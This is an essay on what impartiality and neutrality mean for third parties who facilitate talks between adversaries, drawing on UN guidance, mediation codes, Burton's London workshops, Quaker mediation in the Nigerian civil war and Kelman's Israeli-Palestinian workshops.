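# Impartiality and neutrality in facilitating talks between adversaries

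## What impartiality and neutrality mean for a third party

A third party is anyone who helps adversaries talk without belonging to one of the delegations, such as a foreign government, a United Nations envoy, a bishop or a university institute. People often discuss impartiality and neutrality when they argue about who is fit for the role. An impartial third party treats the parties even-handedly in how the talks are run. A neutral one has no view on the substance of the dispute and no stake in its outcome. The chair of a school debate who has firm opinions on the motion but gives both teams the same eight minutes is impartial but not neutral.

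The difference between impartiality and neutrality matters because the parties must decide whom to accept as a mediator, and usually nobody can force them to accept anyone. The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) treats consent as critical to mediation, lists the mediator's acceptability among the things that help to win it, and warns that a party may withdraw it later. A party can check a candidate's neutrality in advance, at least roughly, since publications, employers and nationality are matters of record. Impartiality shows only once the talks are under way, when replacing the mediator is difficult. That may be one reason why parties ask about neutrality when they need fair handling. But a strict demand for neutrality can exclude useful candidates, because most people who know a dispute well enough to help have formed opinions about it.

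### Roles and settings

The United Nations defines mediation as a process in which a third party helps two or more parties, with their consent, to prevent, manage or resolve a conflict by developing agreements that all of them can accept. A mediator works towards an agreement and may propose terms. According to the UN, mediators usually have considerable freedom to propose procedures, but their freedom to propose substance varies from case to case. A facilitator runs the discussion and does not press for particular terms. A convener starts the talks, chooses the topic and participants, and finds the money. One institute may do all of this, or it may convene a meeting and bring in an outsider to chair it. Conveners are easy to overlook, but they settle who attends and what is discussed before the first session, and even a scrupulous chair cannot correct an unbalanced choice of participants.

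Much of this work is unofficial. Track II is dialogue between non-officials of rival states, often retired officials and academics whose governments still listen to them. In Track 1.5, some serving officials join them, typically in a private capacity. An article in Canadian Government Executive announcing the book *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* distinguishes Track II from a backchannel, in which participants talk quietly on behalf of their governments and under their instructions. Track II participants have no such instructions. The hope is that they will take new ideas home and that someone in office will listen.

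The characteristic format is the problem-solving workshop, a private, unofficial meeting in which influential people from both sides analyse their conflict with a facilitator's help. Participants speak without committing anyone, and Kelman (1998), in *Interactive Problem Solving*, insisted that workshops are not negotiating sessions and cannot substitute for official negotiations. Rouhana, in *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, adopts a definition of the wider field that includes an "impartial third party" of social scientists, but complains that practitioners seldom describe what this third party does, including how directive it is, what agenda it prepares, and whether it steers people towards their feelings about the enemy, their stereotypes, or the politics of the conflict. Any of these choices could suit one delegation better than the other, so defining the third party as impartial does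 little to show that it is.

### Five questions in one

"Is this person neutral?" sounds like a single question. It runs together at least five:

- Does the third party treat both sides alike?
- Does the third party hold a view on the substance?
- Does the third party gain or lose by the outcome?
- Does the third party have ties to one side?
- Does the third party appear fair to each side?

In a hypothetical case, two rival states send delegations to a private meeting about a new kind of missile. One state has proposed a ban on testing it, and the other opposes the ban. The chair is a physicist who has argued for a ban in the newspapers. She gives both delegations equal time and equal say over the agenda.

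The facilitator treats the two delegations equally, judging by minutes and agenda items. She would also have to put equally hard questions to both, which is more difficult to measure. She plainly fails any test that requires her to have no views, and it is awkward for her that her view matches one delegation's position. But her view is about missiles rather than states, and she would agree with the other government if it had proposed the ban.

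Her articles cannot show whether she has a stake. She would gain from a ban if it brought her laboratory the contract for the monitoring equipment. If her salary is the same either way, she has no material stake, though a ban would vindicate her in public, and scientists care about that. Her ties are separate from her stake. She might be a citizen of the state that wants the ban and a former adviser to its defence ministry. She might also come from the state that opposes it, in which case her ties would favour one side and her opinion the other.

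Unlike the other questions, the question of appearance depends on how each delegation sees the physicist, so examining her alone cannot answer it. The delegation that opposes the ban may have read her articles and hear advocacy in everything she asks. Or it may decide that a known opinion is easier to discount than a hidden one. The two delegations may disagree about her, and either may change its mind by the third meeting.

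A retired ambassador from a distant country who facilitates missile talks may be neutral, with no opinion on missiles, no financial stake in them and no friends in either capital. But he is not impartial if he lets the higher-ranking delegation talk for most of the morning.

The National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP), which convenes unofficial dialogues, describes such diplomacy in *Track I.5 & Track II Diplomacy* as the basis of its approach to resolving conflicts and "promoting America's strategic interest". The committee thus openly declares a tie to the United States and a stake in the outcome, but this does not show how fairly its chairs run a meeting. Funding can also create ties and stakes, though less visibly. Foundations and some governments pay for most Track II work, and according to the article in Canadian Government Executive, a third party's integrity depends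 on refusing money that comes with conditions and being completely open about who is paying.

A third party can act well and still appear partial. The peace researcher Svensson (2013), in *Research on Bias in Mediation*, gives the example of Norway, which mediated in Sri Lanka between the government and the Tamil Tigers, a rebel movement. Norway supported the Tigers' organisation for the peace process, a step that Svensson considers necessary for transforming the conflict, and came across as more partial to the rebels than to the Sinhalese majority. Szejda and Ebesu Hubbard (2019), in *Neutrality and satisfaction in the mediation session*, found that symmetry and transparency help a mediator manage the parties' perceptions of neutrality in ordinary mediation sessions. Their sample was small and possibly skewed, so the finding is only suggestive, but people may infer a mediator's neutrality,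 which they cannot see directly, from how the mediator treats them.

### The United Nations guidance of 2012

The UN Secretary-General issued the *Guidance* at the General Assembly's request, drawing on the experience of states, regional bodies, non-governmental organisations and mediators. Impartiality is one of its eight "fundamentals". The *Guidance* expects mediators to keep the talks balanced and fair to everyone involved, to be in a position to speak with anyone whose involvement matters for a resolution, and to have no material interest in the outcome. It says impartiality is "not synonymous with neutrality", because a mediator, especially a UN mediator, typically has a mandate to uphold certain universal principles and may have to make them explicitly known to the parties.

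The practical duties that follow are short enough to list. Mediators should:

- ensure that the process and the treatment of the parties are fair and balanced, and seek to demonstrate it, including through how they communicate;
- be open with the parties about the laws and norms that guide their involvement;
- refuse support from outsiders if its conditions would affect the impartiality of the process;
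- avoid association with punitive measures that others take against a party, and keep public criticism of the parties to a minimum while speaking frankly in private;
- hand over to another mediator or organisation if they feel unable to keep a balanced and impartial approach.

The last duty lets the mediator decide whether to withdraw. It does not require a mediator to withdraw because one side has complained, which is probably wise, since a party losing ground in the talks has a strong incentive to complain.

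This gives clear answers to some of the five questions but not all. A mediator must treat the parties in a balanced way and try to make that balance visible. A mediator must also have no material interest, but the drafters do not say what counts as material, so it is unclear whether the term covers a reputation for brokering deals, which could be valuable. They are noncommittal about ties, writing that when choosing which organisation should lead, proximity to the parties should be "neither dismissed nor taken for granted as an automatic advantage".

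The *Guidance* permits mediators to express views on principles that come with their mandate, such as those of the UN Charter and international law. For instance, UN mediators cannot endorse a peace agreement that grants amnesty for genocide or war crimes, and they must say so, though without overtly becoming advocates. The *Guidance* neither forbids nor clearly permits personal opinions, such as a mediator's opinion about where the border should run or the physicist's opinion about missiles.

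Codes for professional mediators similarly treat bias separately from stakes and ties. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), from the American Arbitration Association, American Bar Association and Association for Conflict Resolution, define impartiality as "freedom from favoritism, bias or prejudice", and a mediator who cannot work impartially must decline the case or leave it. Conflicts of interest can arise from involvement with the subject of the dispute or from any past or present relationship with a participant. A mediator must disclose such a conflict and may then continue if all the parties agree, unless it might reasonably be viewed as undermining the integrity of the mediation, in which case the mediator must withdraw whatever the parties want. Fees may not impair impartiality and should not depend on the result. The parties can therefore accept many ties and interests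 once they know of them, but the rules give them no comparable power to excuse favouritism.

### How usage varies

Authors define impartiality and neutrality differently, so a reader who applies one author's definitions to another's work will misread it. The chapter *Mediator impartiality* in *A Theory of Mediators' Ethics* (2016) traces the confusion to the word "neutrality" itself. Someone who challenges a mediator's neutrality may mean that the mediator favoured a party, or may be making the different charge that the mediator had an interest in the process or outcome that conflicted with a party's. Codes of conduct now rarely use the word.

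Practitioners have not followed the codes' definitions. According to the Kluwer Mediation Blog's *Is mediator neutrality holding us back in conflict resolution* (2025), some take neutrality to mean having no earlier relationship with the parties and impartiality to mean unbiased conduct, while others use the words interchangeably. A UN ombudsman writing in UN Today borrows another definition from the mediation scholar Christopher Moore, in which neutrality means that the mediator expects no benefit from a party in return for favouring it. On that account, neither principle stops a mediator from having personal opinions or sympathising more with one side. *The ethics of neutrality in international mediation* (2025) gives the conventional meaning of neutrality as absence of bias plus equal distance from the parties, which combines conduct and ties in one term. In *Impartiality and Neutrality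 in Mediation*, Gaffney puts forward a replacement from the literature, the "multi-partial" mediator, who is actively committed to every party at once rather than distant from all of them. Where one person cannot manage this, a balanced team of third parties whose members lean towards different sides may be able to.

The Red Cross defines impartiality and neutrality for humanitarian work, not for facilitating talks. Both are among the seven Fundamental Principles that the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement proclaimed in Vienna in 1965 and that other humanitarian organisations have widely adopted. Nils Melzer, a director at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), explains them in *Interview with Nils Melzer* (Demeyere, 2024). Neutrality means taking no side in hostilities and staying out of political, racial, religious and ideological controversies. Impartiality means helping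 people according to need alone, without discrimination, with the most urgent cases first. Impartial relief can therefore be very unequal, because if nearly all the wounded are on one side of the front, nearly all the doctors will be there too. A facilitator who divided speaking time by need in the same way would meet strong objections.

Red Cross neutrality is also a rule of behaviour more than a state of mind. Melzer denies that it expresses moral indifference, and the ICRC takes strong positions on violations of humanitarian law, usually raising them confidentially with the authorities responsible. In *Sixty years on*, its director-general, Krähenbühl (2025), presents neutrality as a working tool. He credits it with letting the ICRC act as a trusted intermediary in October 2025, when it facilitated the transfer of hostages, detainees and the remains of the dead between the parties in Israel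 and the occupied territories. A delegate can be neutral in this sense while privately thinking that one army is in the wrong.

Political scientists mostly write about bias, meaning preferences closer to one party's than to the other's, and they tend not to distinguish between its opposites, impartiality and neutrality. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, calls a mediator who is indifferent between the possible settlements "unbiased or neutral" and derives this definition from an earlier scholar's idea of impartiality, treating all three terms as equivalent. Svensson also contrasts "biased" with "neutral", but judges the bias of international mediators by whether they have previously supported one side, not by their preferences. A state with such a history may no longer have a strong preference; it can have armed a government for years yet no longer care much which settlement that government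 signs. Svensson also notes that some scholars make impartiality part of the definition of a mediator, which leaves no biased mediators to compare with unbiased ones.

According to Svensson (2009), in *Who Brings Which Peace?*, even neutral mediators get involved mainly because they want the war to end. They care very much that the parties reach an agreement, though they may not mind which one.

### Four positions

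Writers on third parties disagree about which of the five questions a good candidate has to pass. In the most traditional view, the third party should have no stake in the conflict and no opinion about it. Oran Young, whom Kydd quotes, argued in 1967 that the parties must see the third party as "having nothing to gain from aiding either protagonist". A more permissive view, close to that of the United Nations, is that third parties must act even-handedly but may hold convictions openly. Others prefer an insider-partial mediator to an outsider-neutral one. The insider-partial comes from within the conflict, and the parties trust them because of their lasting ties. The parties trust the outsider-neutral for having no ties to either side and no interest in the result. Kydd himself argues that a mediator who favours one side can be more believable to that side, particularly when warning it that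 the enemy will fight and that it should concede something.

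## The case for a third party with no stake and no view

The traditional case starts from the third party's weakness. In *The Intermediaries*, Young (1967) developed a theory of third parties in international crises and applied it to the UN Secretary-General and to possible crises between the United States and the Soviet Union. No outsider could have forced either superpower to back down. An outsider could carry a proposal or confirm a fact, but only if neither government suspected it of working for the other. This fits Young's condition that a third party has a meaningful role only if both sides see it as having nothing to gain from helping either.

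The condition concerns only whether the parties believe the third party stands to gain. A third party can therefore meet it while having opinions about the dispute or badly wanting it to end. One with a secret stake would also meet it until somebody found out, and one with no stake would fail it if a government wrongly suspected otherwise. Young called this quality impartiality, although it refers to the third party's stake and not to how anyone runs the talks.

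*A Critical Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Techniques* (du Pisani, 1988) notes that Young also expected third parties to collect data and verify statements. A third party's report that the missiles have left their site is of little use to a government that thinks the third party would gain by deceiving it.

### Burton's controlled communication

John Burton, a political scientist at University College London, wanted the third party to have no view as well as no stake. In his method, "controlled communication", a panel of academics meets representatives of the opposing sides, asks questions, and explains how conflicts in general begin and escalate. The panel does not persuade anyone, check whether statements are true, judge whose argument is better, or offer solutions. Burton believed that hostile states act largely on misperceptions, which better communication can correct. On this theory,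 parties that correct their misperceptions may find an outcome that requires neither to compromise, so a mediator who proposes a compromise has misunderstood the problem.

The restraint came partly from social work. Christopher Mitchell, a conflict researcher and colleague of Burton's, recalls that Burton had been reading about casework, in which the caseworker supports clients without condemning them and helps them find their own answers. Burton applied this to governments. "Neither side is more right than the other," he wrote in a 1969 book that du Pisani quotes at length. Panel members could not call an action right or wrong, legal or illegal, defensive or aggressive.

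Burton wanted panel members who had worked on conflict as social scientists and could identify with both parties, and he told them not to impose theories or suggest political solutions. He also wanted them to be "ignorant of the situation", with no earlier study of it and no partisan attitude, because he thought only the parties could say which issues mattered to them.

Critics doubted the theory behind this approach. Yalem, for example, objected in 1971 that many conflicts come from real incompatibilities of interest, and that better communication may make states more aware of their differences. If Yalem is right, staying silent about solutions has a drawback, because parties who understand each other perfectly may still need someone to propose a compromise.

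### The London meetings of 1965–66

According to Christopher Mitchell, academic critics had challenged Burton to show that his ideas worked where diplomats had failed. Burton had contacts in Indonesia and chose as his test case Confrontation, Indonesia's low-level armed campaign against the new federation of Malaysia and its inclusion of Sabah and Sarawak in northern Borneo. Singapore, which had just left the federation, took part in the talks separately from Malaysia.

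The three governments each sent two representatives to London in December 1965, some of them senior officials and others nominated by ministers. They met at a medical research foundation under the auspices of the Tavistock Institute, a British centre for the study of groups and organisations. The panel had ten members: three social psychologists, two political scientists, two specialists in industrial relations, an international lawyer, a historian of the region and a chairman experienced in running small meetings. Burton had planned a single week, but the meetings continued at intervals until May 1966, and officials from two more governments joined at the parties' suggestion.

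The talks had no agenda, though the organisers had a procedure in mind. They would hear each side's account, work out what each side feared, and circulate a list of requests until everyone could accept it. Each state would then act on the list by itself from an agreed date, without a treaty or a public statement. The procedure proved too rigid, and the panel did not keep to its role. According to Burton, the social psychologists diagnosed root causes, the lawyer wanted to draft heads of agreement, and the political scientists diverted the talk to whatever seemed significant to them.

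Fred Emery, a panel member from the Tavistock Institute, gives a similar account in *The Rationalization of Conflict* (1966). He thought there were too many academics in the room, which tempted them to perform for one another. One academic tried to have each delegation list its pay-offs, as in bargaining, and the delegates firmly refused. There was also "one very angry scene" when delegates suspected some academics of wanting to build communal tensions into the theory of the conflict. After such mistakes, the panel became less formal, and the delegates began to help one another describe their problems.

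Burton's second workshop, on Cyprus in the autumn of 1966, kept closer to the method. Two Greek Cypriots and two Turkish Cypriots spent the first two days presenting their communities' views, sometimes very emotionally, while the panel only asked questions. On the third day the panel used examples from other conflicts to explain ideas such as mirror images, in which each side sees itself as peaceful and the other as aggressive. The delegates agreed that the ideas fitted those conflicts but insisted that their own was unique. By the fourth day they were starting to share a vocabulary, and on the fifth they looked for areas of agreement.

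Even a panel that proposes nothing can steer the talks. When academics in the first workshop raised Sabah and Sarawak directly, the delegates defended their governments' public positions. Emery reports that progress came only when the discussion shifted to the British forces based in Singapore and Malaya. The shift followed the organisers' earlier decision to begin with an issue that was close to the main quarrel but on which the parties' interests converged. Emery lists "guiding the conflicting parties toward solutions" among the panel's contributions, which is hard to reconcile with Burton's rule unless choosing the topic has no effect. Emery also thought that panel members could guide the parties better the more they knew about the area, which is nearly the opposite of asking that they know nothing about it.

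How much the meetings achieved is uncertain. Emery told an audience in June 1966 that the change of topic had "led quite quickly to a resolution of the conflict". Christopher Mitchell makes the smaller claim that ideas and drafts from London contributed to the settlement that officials reached in Bangkok and Manila. He refers to strong evidence for this but does not set it out. Both men belonged to Burton's circle. Thompson writes in *"The Greatest Success of British Diplomacy in East Asia in Recent Years"?* that historians widely accept that Confrontation ended through bilateral negotiations. Indonesia may have wanted to end the campaign anyway, because General Suharto had taken effective power in March 1966 from President Sukarno, who had launched it. Burton described the first workshop as an academic exercise that he had not designed to end the conflict.

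The meetings are better evidence that such a panel can be acceptable. Officials from three hostile governments kept coming for five months despite some clumsy handling. The Philippines had done worse when it tried to mediate the same dispute in 1964 while pursuing its own claim to Sabah. Lee (2013) uses that failure in *Mediator Impartiality and Mediator Interest* to examine what a mediator's interest can do without impartiality. But Sukarno was still firmly in charge in 1964, so a disinterested panel might have failed then too.

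### Four reasons for wanting an outsider

The most obvious benefit of an outsider is that neither side need fear manipulation. Delegates who suspect the chair of working for the other side will look for traps in the chair's questions. Emery added that a researcher who acts as if obligated to one party can affect only the means of a conflict and is "powerless with respect to the conditions determining the conflict". Emery himself was Australian, and Britain and Australia had troops in Borneo on Malaysia's side. He wrote that panel members had to discipline their tendency to think as Britons or Australians. He decided to serve the region as a whole, but he would feel free to oppose the region's best solution afterwards if it harmed Australia. He conceded that he had not fully thought this out, and it troubled him that his own country might judge such work treasonable.

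When an outsider proposes nothing, the result is also more clearly the parties' own. Burton held that only the parties could arrive at a successful solution, and that mediators prejudice their own position by making suggestions. Delegates can disown a mediator's plan when it runs into trouble, and their opponents at home can attack it as foreign. But this is only a reason to keep quiet about solutions, and a facilitator with a firm opinion and enough self-control could do that as well as one with no opinion.

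When participants return home, they have to defend having attended. Emery noted that even being seen to question one's own side's position can have serious political consequences. The organisers in London therefore enforced secrecy and prepared a cover story. They also kept decisions out of the meetings and let participants choose what to tell their governments. An official can explain a trip to an academic seminar more easily than one to a meeting run by the enemy's ally. The protection is limited, though. Du Pisani reports that some participants in a workshop on Northern Ireland, run by the Yale psychologist Leonard Doob and his associates, suffered considerable intimidation and victimisation.

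Finally, confidences should be safer with someone who cannot profit from them. Mediators often see each side alone, and a delegate may reveal what their government would accept. A third party with a stake in the outcome has a reason to pass this on. Academics are tempted to publish instead. Burton had written up the dispute by January 1966, in *A case study in the application of international theory*, four months before the meetings ended. Emery's talk in June revealed little of the discussions, but it named the three governments and the issue on which they had shifted their positions.

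### Professional codes and nationality

Codes for professional mediators turn these worries into duties, mostly about money and relationships. The American *Model Standards* prohibit fees that depend on the result, which removes one obvious stake. They also require mediators to disclose their ties, so the parties can object before they have confided anything. Katsoris (2016) points out in *Does Nationality Influence Neutrality?* that mediators must also avoid conduct that appears partial. That rule comes close to Young's condition, since it covers whether the parties believe the mediator is impartial as well as whether the mediator actually is. Katsoris finds the codes confusing when read together. The International Mediation Institute requires unbiased conduct and fair, respectful treatment, while the World Trade Organization's rules use "impartial" several times without defining it.

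A mediator's opinions are harder to regulate. Lawrence Susskind, of the Consensus Building Institute at MIT, told a conference of mediators in 2017 that they should avoid political activism so as to remain available for future disputes (Kempthorne, 2018, *Just how important is neutrality in mediation?*). Listeners took this as advice to keep their views private, and many found it provocative. Kempthorne objected that silence is only a facade of neutrality, and asked whether it is ethical to maintain it so that the parties do not choose someone else. Even so, Kempthorne concluded that a mediator's opinions are private as long as the mediator keeps confidences and does not advocate for one side. Kempthorne suspects that, in practice, mediators disclose little beyond earlier contact with a party or its lawyers.

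Mediators can give up a directorship more easily than a nationality. Katsoris argues that nationality affects how the parties and their communities perceive a mediator, particularly one who seems closer to one side's culture. George Mitchell, a former American senator, chaired the talks that produced the Good Friday Agreement in Northern Ireland, but resigned as US envoy to the Israelis and Palestinians after two years without a settlement. Katsoris also discusses Lakhdar Brahimi, the Algerian diplomat who mediated in Syria for the United Nations and resigned in 2014, and thinks that a perception of bias against the Syrian government damaged his chances. Mitchell was American in both of his negotiations, so his nationality alone can hardly explain the different outcomes. The parties may have been reacting to what they associated with his country, but the conflicts differed in too many other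 ways for these cases to settle the question.

Events in a mediator's home country can have the same effect. In April 2009 protesters in Oslo took over the Sri Lankan embassy, and the Sri Lankan government complained that Norway, which had mediated in its civil war, had ignored requests for protection. Lee presents impartiality as having decided the outcome of Norway's mediation, which may overstate its importance. The government had already abandoned the truce in January 2008, and by April 2009 it was weeks from military victory and had little need for any mediator.

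### Whether anyone is neutral

Many practitioners think the ideal is a fiction. Katsoris cites writers who regard neutrality as the most pervasive and misleading myth about mediation, and quotes Roger Fisher, a Harvard lawyer who had sat on Burton's first panel, describing the neutral mediator as "an eunuch from mars, totally powerless". In an interview published by Civil Rights Mediation, the American mediator Renaldo Rivera compares neutrality to objectivity, doubts that it is possible, and says he tries to be impartial instead. Another interviewee, in *Did you ever have a need to strike a balance*, recalls that colleagues stopped calling themselves neutral because they had an interest in getting people to comply with civil rights law.

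*Mediator Impartiality: Banishing the Chimera* (Smith, 1994) defends impartiality against a different charge, that mediators can succeed without it. Smith argues that researchers have lumped together different styles of mediation. Impartiality may matter less when a powerful mediator coerces the parties, but it is vital when mediation is non-coercive, private and voluntary. Burton's meetings fit the second description well. If Smith is right, the record of states that mediate with arms and money, some of them close to being combatants themselves, is weak evidence about a panel of academics in London. The same is true of Saadia Touval's claim that mediators in international conflicts are rarely indifferent to the outcome. But Smith's argument is about when parties need impartiality, and it would hold even if no mediator could be perfectly neutral.

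The sceptics are probably right that nobody comes to a dispute without opinions or sympathies. Burton's panel also had a stake, since its members wanted to show that their method worked. Kempthorne adds that mediators tend to favour settlement as such, which can hurt a party that would do better without one. These objections don't refute Young's condition, because wanting an experiment to succeed is different from gaining by Indonesia's success against Malaysia. An academic on a university salary has less to gain from either side's victory than a government that sells weapons to one of them. But a facilitator can't avoid influencing the substance, because somebody has to choose the next question. Sara Cobb and Janet Rifkin go further and argue that neutral practice can let one party's story dominate.

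A separate objection is that mediators cannot show they are neutral. This weakens Young's position more, because that position depends on what the parties believe. Parties cannot learn a mediator's private opinions from public records. A mediator who has no view looks the same as one who is following Susskind's advice, and a party that discovers a hidden opinion halfway through the talks may wonder what else the mediator has hidden. Burton's delegates had some protection even if they did not trust the panel, because the meetings made no decisions and the delegates reported to their own governments and could stop coming. They could also watch how the panel behaved when they challenged it, but a chair with well-known opinions could have passed that test too.

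## The case for even-handed conduct with openly held convictions

Some writers and practitioners conclude that, since a third party cannot prove it has no opinions, it should say what it thinks and then treat both sides fairly. The scholar Mulcahy, whose argument the Kluwer Mediation Blog summarises, wants mediators to acknowledge their biases and values instead of feigning impartiality, so that the parties can make informed decisions about the process. Susskind, by contrast, advised mediators to keep their views private. Kempthorne wondered whether that advice would also require mediators to stop voting or giving money to non-profits that lobby for change.

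A facilitator who thinks one delegation is wrong must still give it a fair hearing. The UN guidance allows convictions that come with the mandate, but some third parties have gone further and brought their own.

### Multipartiality and balanced partiality

A multipartial facilitator is committed to both delegations and has to take the fears of each seriously, even if this means spending the morning on one side's grievance and the afternoon on the other's. Multipartiality therefore requires more than equal treatment, since a facilitator who kept an equal distance from both delegations could treat them alike by ignoring the fears of both. Gaffney suggests the term partly because mediators find neutrality and impartiality hard to put into practice.

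The Quakers, a religious movement known for its opposition to war, have a similar idea. Mike Yarrow, who wrote a history of their mediation, called their approach "balanced partiality". According to Quakers in the World's *International Mediation and Conciliation*, this means that they do not take sides but care about both, and believe that better mutual understanding will help the parties find a way forward. The University of St Andrews, on its peace museum's website, describes a more demanding approach, in which the mediator represents each party's views as an insider would, but in a balanced way. A mediator could care about both sides without ever arguing for either, but under the St Andrews description they have to explain the rebels' case to the government and the government's case to the rebels with equal conviction.

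### Quakers in the Nigerian civil war

Nigeria's Eastern Region seceded as the Republic of Biafra on 30 May 1967, after massacres of Easterners in the North drove the survivors home. The war lasted thirty months and killed at least half a million people through fighting and hunger. Sampson and Kraybill (1994), in *Religion, the Missing Dimension of Statecraft*, describe Quaker mediation in this war and in Rhodesia. Sampson wrote the Nigerian account, drawing on interviews with leaders of both sides about twenty years later.

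Three Quakers did most of the mediating. Adam Curle was a Harvard professor who had worked in Ghana and western Nigeria, John Volkmar ran a Quaker programme for West African leaders, and Walter Martin worked at the Quaker United Nations Office. They had contacts on both sides before the fighting began. In January 1967 Martin and Curle visited Joseph Iyalla, a Nigerian diplomat at the UN who had once attended a Quaker conference, and offered to carry messages between the parts of the country. That spring Curle and Volkmar spent four weeks touring all the regions and met Emeka Ojukwu, the Eastern governor who would soon lead Biafra.

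Reaching General Yakubu Gowon, the federal head of state, took longer. A letter to his principal secretary failed to get them a meeting, but they succeeded through Edwin Ogbu, a federal official who was still grateful to a Quaker woman through whom he had got a summer job as a student in Florida. On 3 February 1968 they proposed a secret meeting of lower-level officials from the two sides. Gowon was doubtful but let them take the idea to Biafra, warning that federal gunners suspected every flight there of carrying arms. He also asked them to tell Ojukwu that once there was a ceasefire, the federal army would halt and outsiders would police the lines. Leaders asked them to carry messages at least four more times. In all, they made four trips into Biafra and held eight consultations with federal officials.

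Both sides knew that the Quakers opposed war. A former Biafran commissioner recalled that their stance was well known, and some of Gowon's advisers worried that the Quakers would talk him into slowing down the war. The worry was reasonable, because in 1968 an appeal to stop the fighting at once was much closer to Biafra's position than to Nigeria's, even though pacifism may look neutral between the parties to a war. Biafra wanted an immediate and unconditional ceasefire, which would have halted the federal army and left two separate governments in place. Gowon opposed one because the rebels could use it to rearm.

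The Quakers earned trust mostly by undramatic means. They told each side where they had been and whom they had met, but kept back confidences and anything of military use. They also avoided publicity. After the Quakers' first wartime visit to Biafra, federal officials monitored the rebel radio for propaganda about it, heard none, and concluded that the Biafrans were serious about using the Quakers as a channel. The Quakers were also careful about where they stayed. In May 1968, the Commonwealth, the association of Britain and many of its former colonies, convened peace talks in Kampala. Its secretary-general, Arnold Smith, stayed in the same hotel as the Nigerians. Curle thought this a mistake, and he and his wife chose a hotel with no delegation in it. At the next talks, in Addis Ababa, Curle stayed with the Nigerian delegation and the Volkmars with the Biafran one.

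The Quakers could also be blunt. Martin and Curle told Gowon that his aircraft had hit hospitals and markets in Biafra. Gowon was shocked, but said the bombing might at least teach the rebels that they would gain nothing by rebelling. Curle answered that it had persuaded people that the charges of genocide were true and that they might as well fight on. When Volkmar and Martin raised the bombing again a month later, Gowon said he had ordered accurate attacks on military targets only, and that perhaps it was time to reissue the order. In Biafra, the Quakers tried to explain that inexperienced pilots had hit the civilian targets by accident, apparently with little success.

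Burton would have disapproved of much of this, because the Quakers also proposed solutions. Curle wrote that a conciliator tries to move the situation in a direction both sides broadly want, and is not a "passive postman". In Kampala he gave all the parties a paper suggesting a settlement.

Their most important message came during the Addis Ababa talks that August. Eni Njoku, the chief Biafran negotiator, privately told them what terms his government would accept but could not offer openly for fear of looking weak. Biafra would give up its insistence on sovereignty and be flexible about boundaries, ceasefire lines and even its name, but it still needed its own armed force and some international standing. Curle and Volkmar took these terms to Gowon on 14 August, along with their own suggestions for meeting these two conditions and a warning that a federal victory might lead to a long guerrilla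 war. Gowon thought such a war was infeasible. His inner circle argued about whether the concessions meant anything, and two days later officials told Volkmar that the army would advance into the Biafran heartland.

Quakers in the World's *Mediation During the Nigerian Civil War 1967-70* acknowledges that the Quakers never managed to arrange a meeting between the leaders. The war ended with Biafra's surrender in January 1970. Gowon gave the amnesty he had promised, and the reprisals many had feared did not happen. Smith believed the Quakers had strengthened Gowon's resolve against vengeance, though he also said Gowon had always been concerned about it. Ignatius Kogbara, Biafra's representative in London, credited them with persuading his side to attend the peace conferences. These are generous recollections by people who had come to like the Quakers, and Yarrow himself called their effort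 a small footnote to a complicated story.

The evidence that both sides trusted the Quakers is much better. Sampson concludes that every other intermediary struck at least one side as biased. Both sides suspected Smith of serving British interests. Ojukwu, however, credited the Quakers with "an infinite capacity for neutrality", even though they had opposed his war and told his opponent how to end it. His reasons were that they held no office and that their church had no following in Biafra to protect. "No one could say that Biafra was their mission," he said. The Catholic Church and other Western churches, by contrast, were deeply involved in relief work there.

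This is close to Young's condition that the third party must appear to gain nothing from helping either side. The Nigerian case is therefore good evidence that a third party can have strong, well-known convictions and still keep the trust of both sides. It is little evidence about a third party with a stake, because neither side thought the Quakers had one.

### Kelman's Israeli–Palestinian workshops

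Herbert Kelman had far closer ties to the conflict in which he worked. He grew up in Vienna, where he studied Hebrew and belonged to a Zionist youth group, according to *A real Mensch*, an obituary by Zalzberg (2022). His family escaped to Belgium a year after Nazi Germany annexed Austria, and later reached the United States. In an interview with Tibon (2017) for the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, Kelman said he came from a "proud Zionist family" and recalled a story from his sister's diary. Some Jewish boys at her school had decided to solve the Arab problem in Palestine by making the Arabs leave, and Kelman, then 11, told her that nobody could force them out. At 90 he still believed the two peoples had to share the land.

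Burton invited Kelman, who had become a social psychologist, to join the panel for the 1966 Cyprus workshop, and Kelman immediately thought of trying the method on the Arab–Israeli conflict. But when he and his colleague Stephen Cohen planned a first workshop for their Harvard seminar in 1971, they decided against that subject because both were Jewish and they did not think they could truly present themselves as a third party. Their students replied that the issue was clearly important to them, and the two men, as Kelman put it, "allowed ourselves to be persuaded".

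The students had explained why Kelman and Cohen would work hard at it, but not why a Palestinian should trust them. Kelman responded by changing the team. After the 1973 war he made the project his priority and travelled around the Middle East with what Nicholasen, in *In Conversation with Herbert C. Kelman*, calls a "balanced" team, which included two Jewish-American and three Arab-American social scientists and his wife, Rose. He continued with different partners and formats until 2013. Kelman estimated that about 400 Israelis and Palestinians took part in more than seventy sessions.

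He preferred participants who had political influence but no official position to defend, such as parliamentarians, party activists, journalists and former officials. Kelman and Cohen write in *The Problem-Solving Workshop* that they designed the setting, agenda, ground rules and their own interventions to encourage analysis. In *Interactive Conflict Resolution* (2000), Harold Saunders, a former US official who worked on Henry Kissinger's Arab–Israeli negotiations, lists the ground rules that most such dialogues share. Participants listen without interrupting, keep to time limits, answer questions as directly as they can, and try to see the problem as the other side does. They usually agree not to quote anyone outside the room, and not to discuss the substance in public unless everyone consents.

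Kelman did not hide his background. *Interaktive Problemlösung*, a German version of his 1999 account of thirty years' work, opens with a personal foreword about his Jewish family. He also did not claim to be indifferent to the result, and his theory of conflict resolution justifies this better than his students did. In an essay on reconciliation, Kelman argues that a real resolution meets both sides' needs, such as identity, security and justice, and that the two sides are more committed to an agreement they reach together than to one that outside powers broker or impose. A facilitator who wants this kind of outcome has no reason to help one side beat the other, since a result that satisfied only the Israelis would be a failure. He also has a reason to restrain himself, because the agreement has to be the parties' own.

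This is a good argument, but it covers only favouritism between Israelis and Palestinians. Kelman wanted each people to accept the other as an authentic nation with a claim to the land, which some Israelis and some Palestinians refused to do. He openly sided with the compromisers against the maximalists in each camp on this question.

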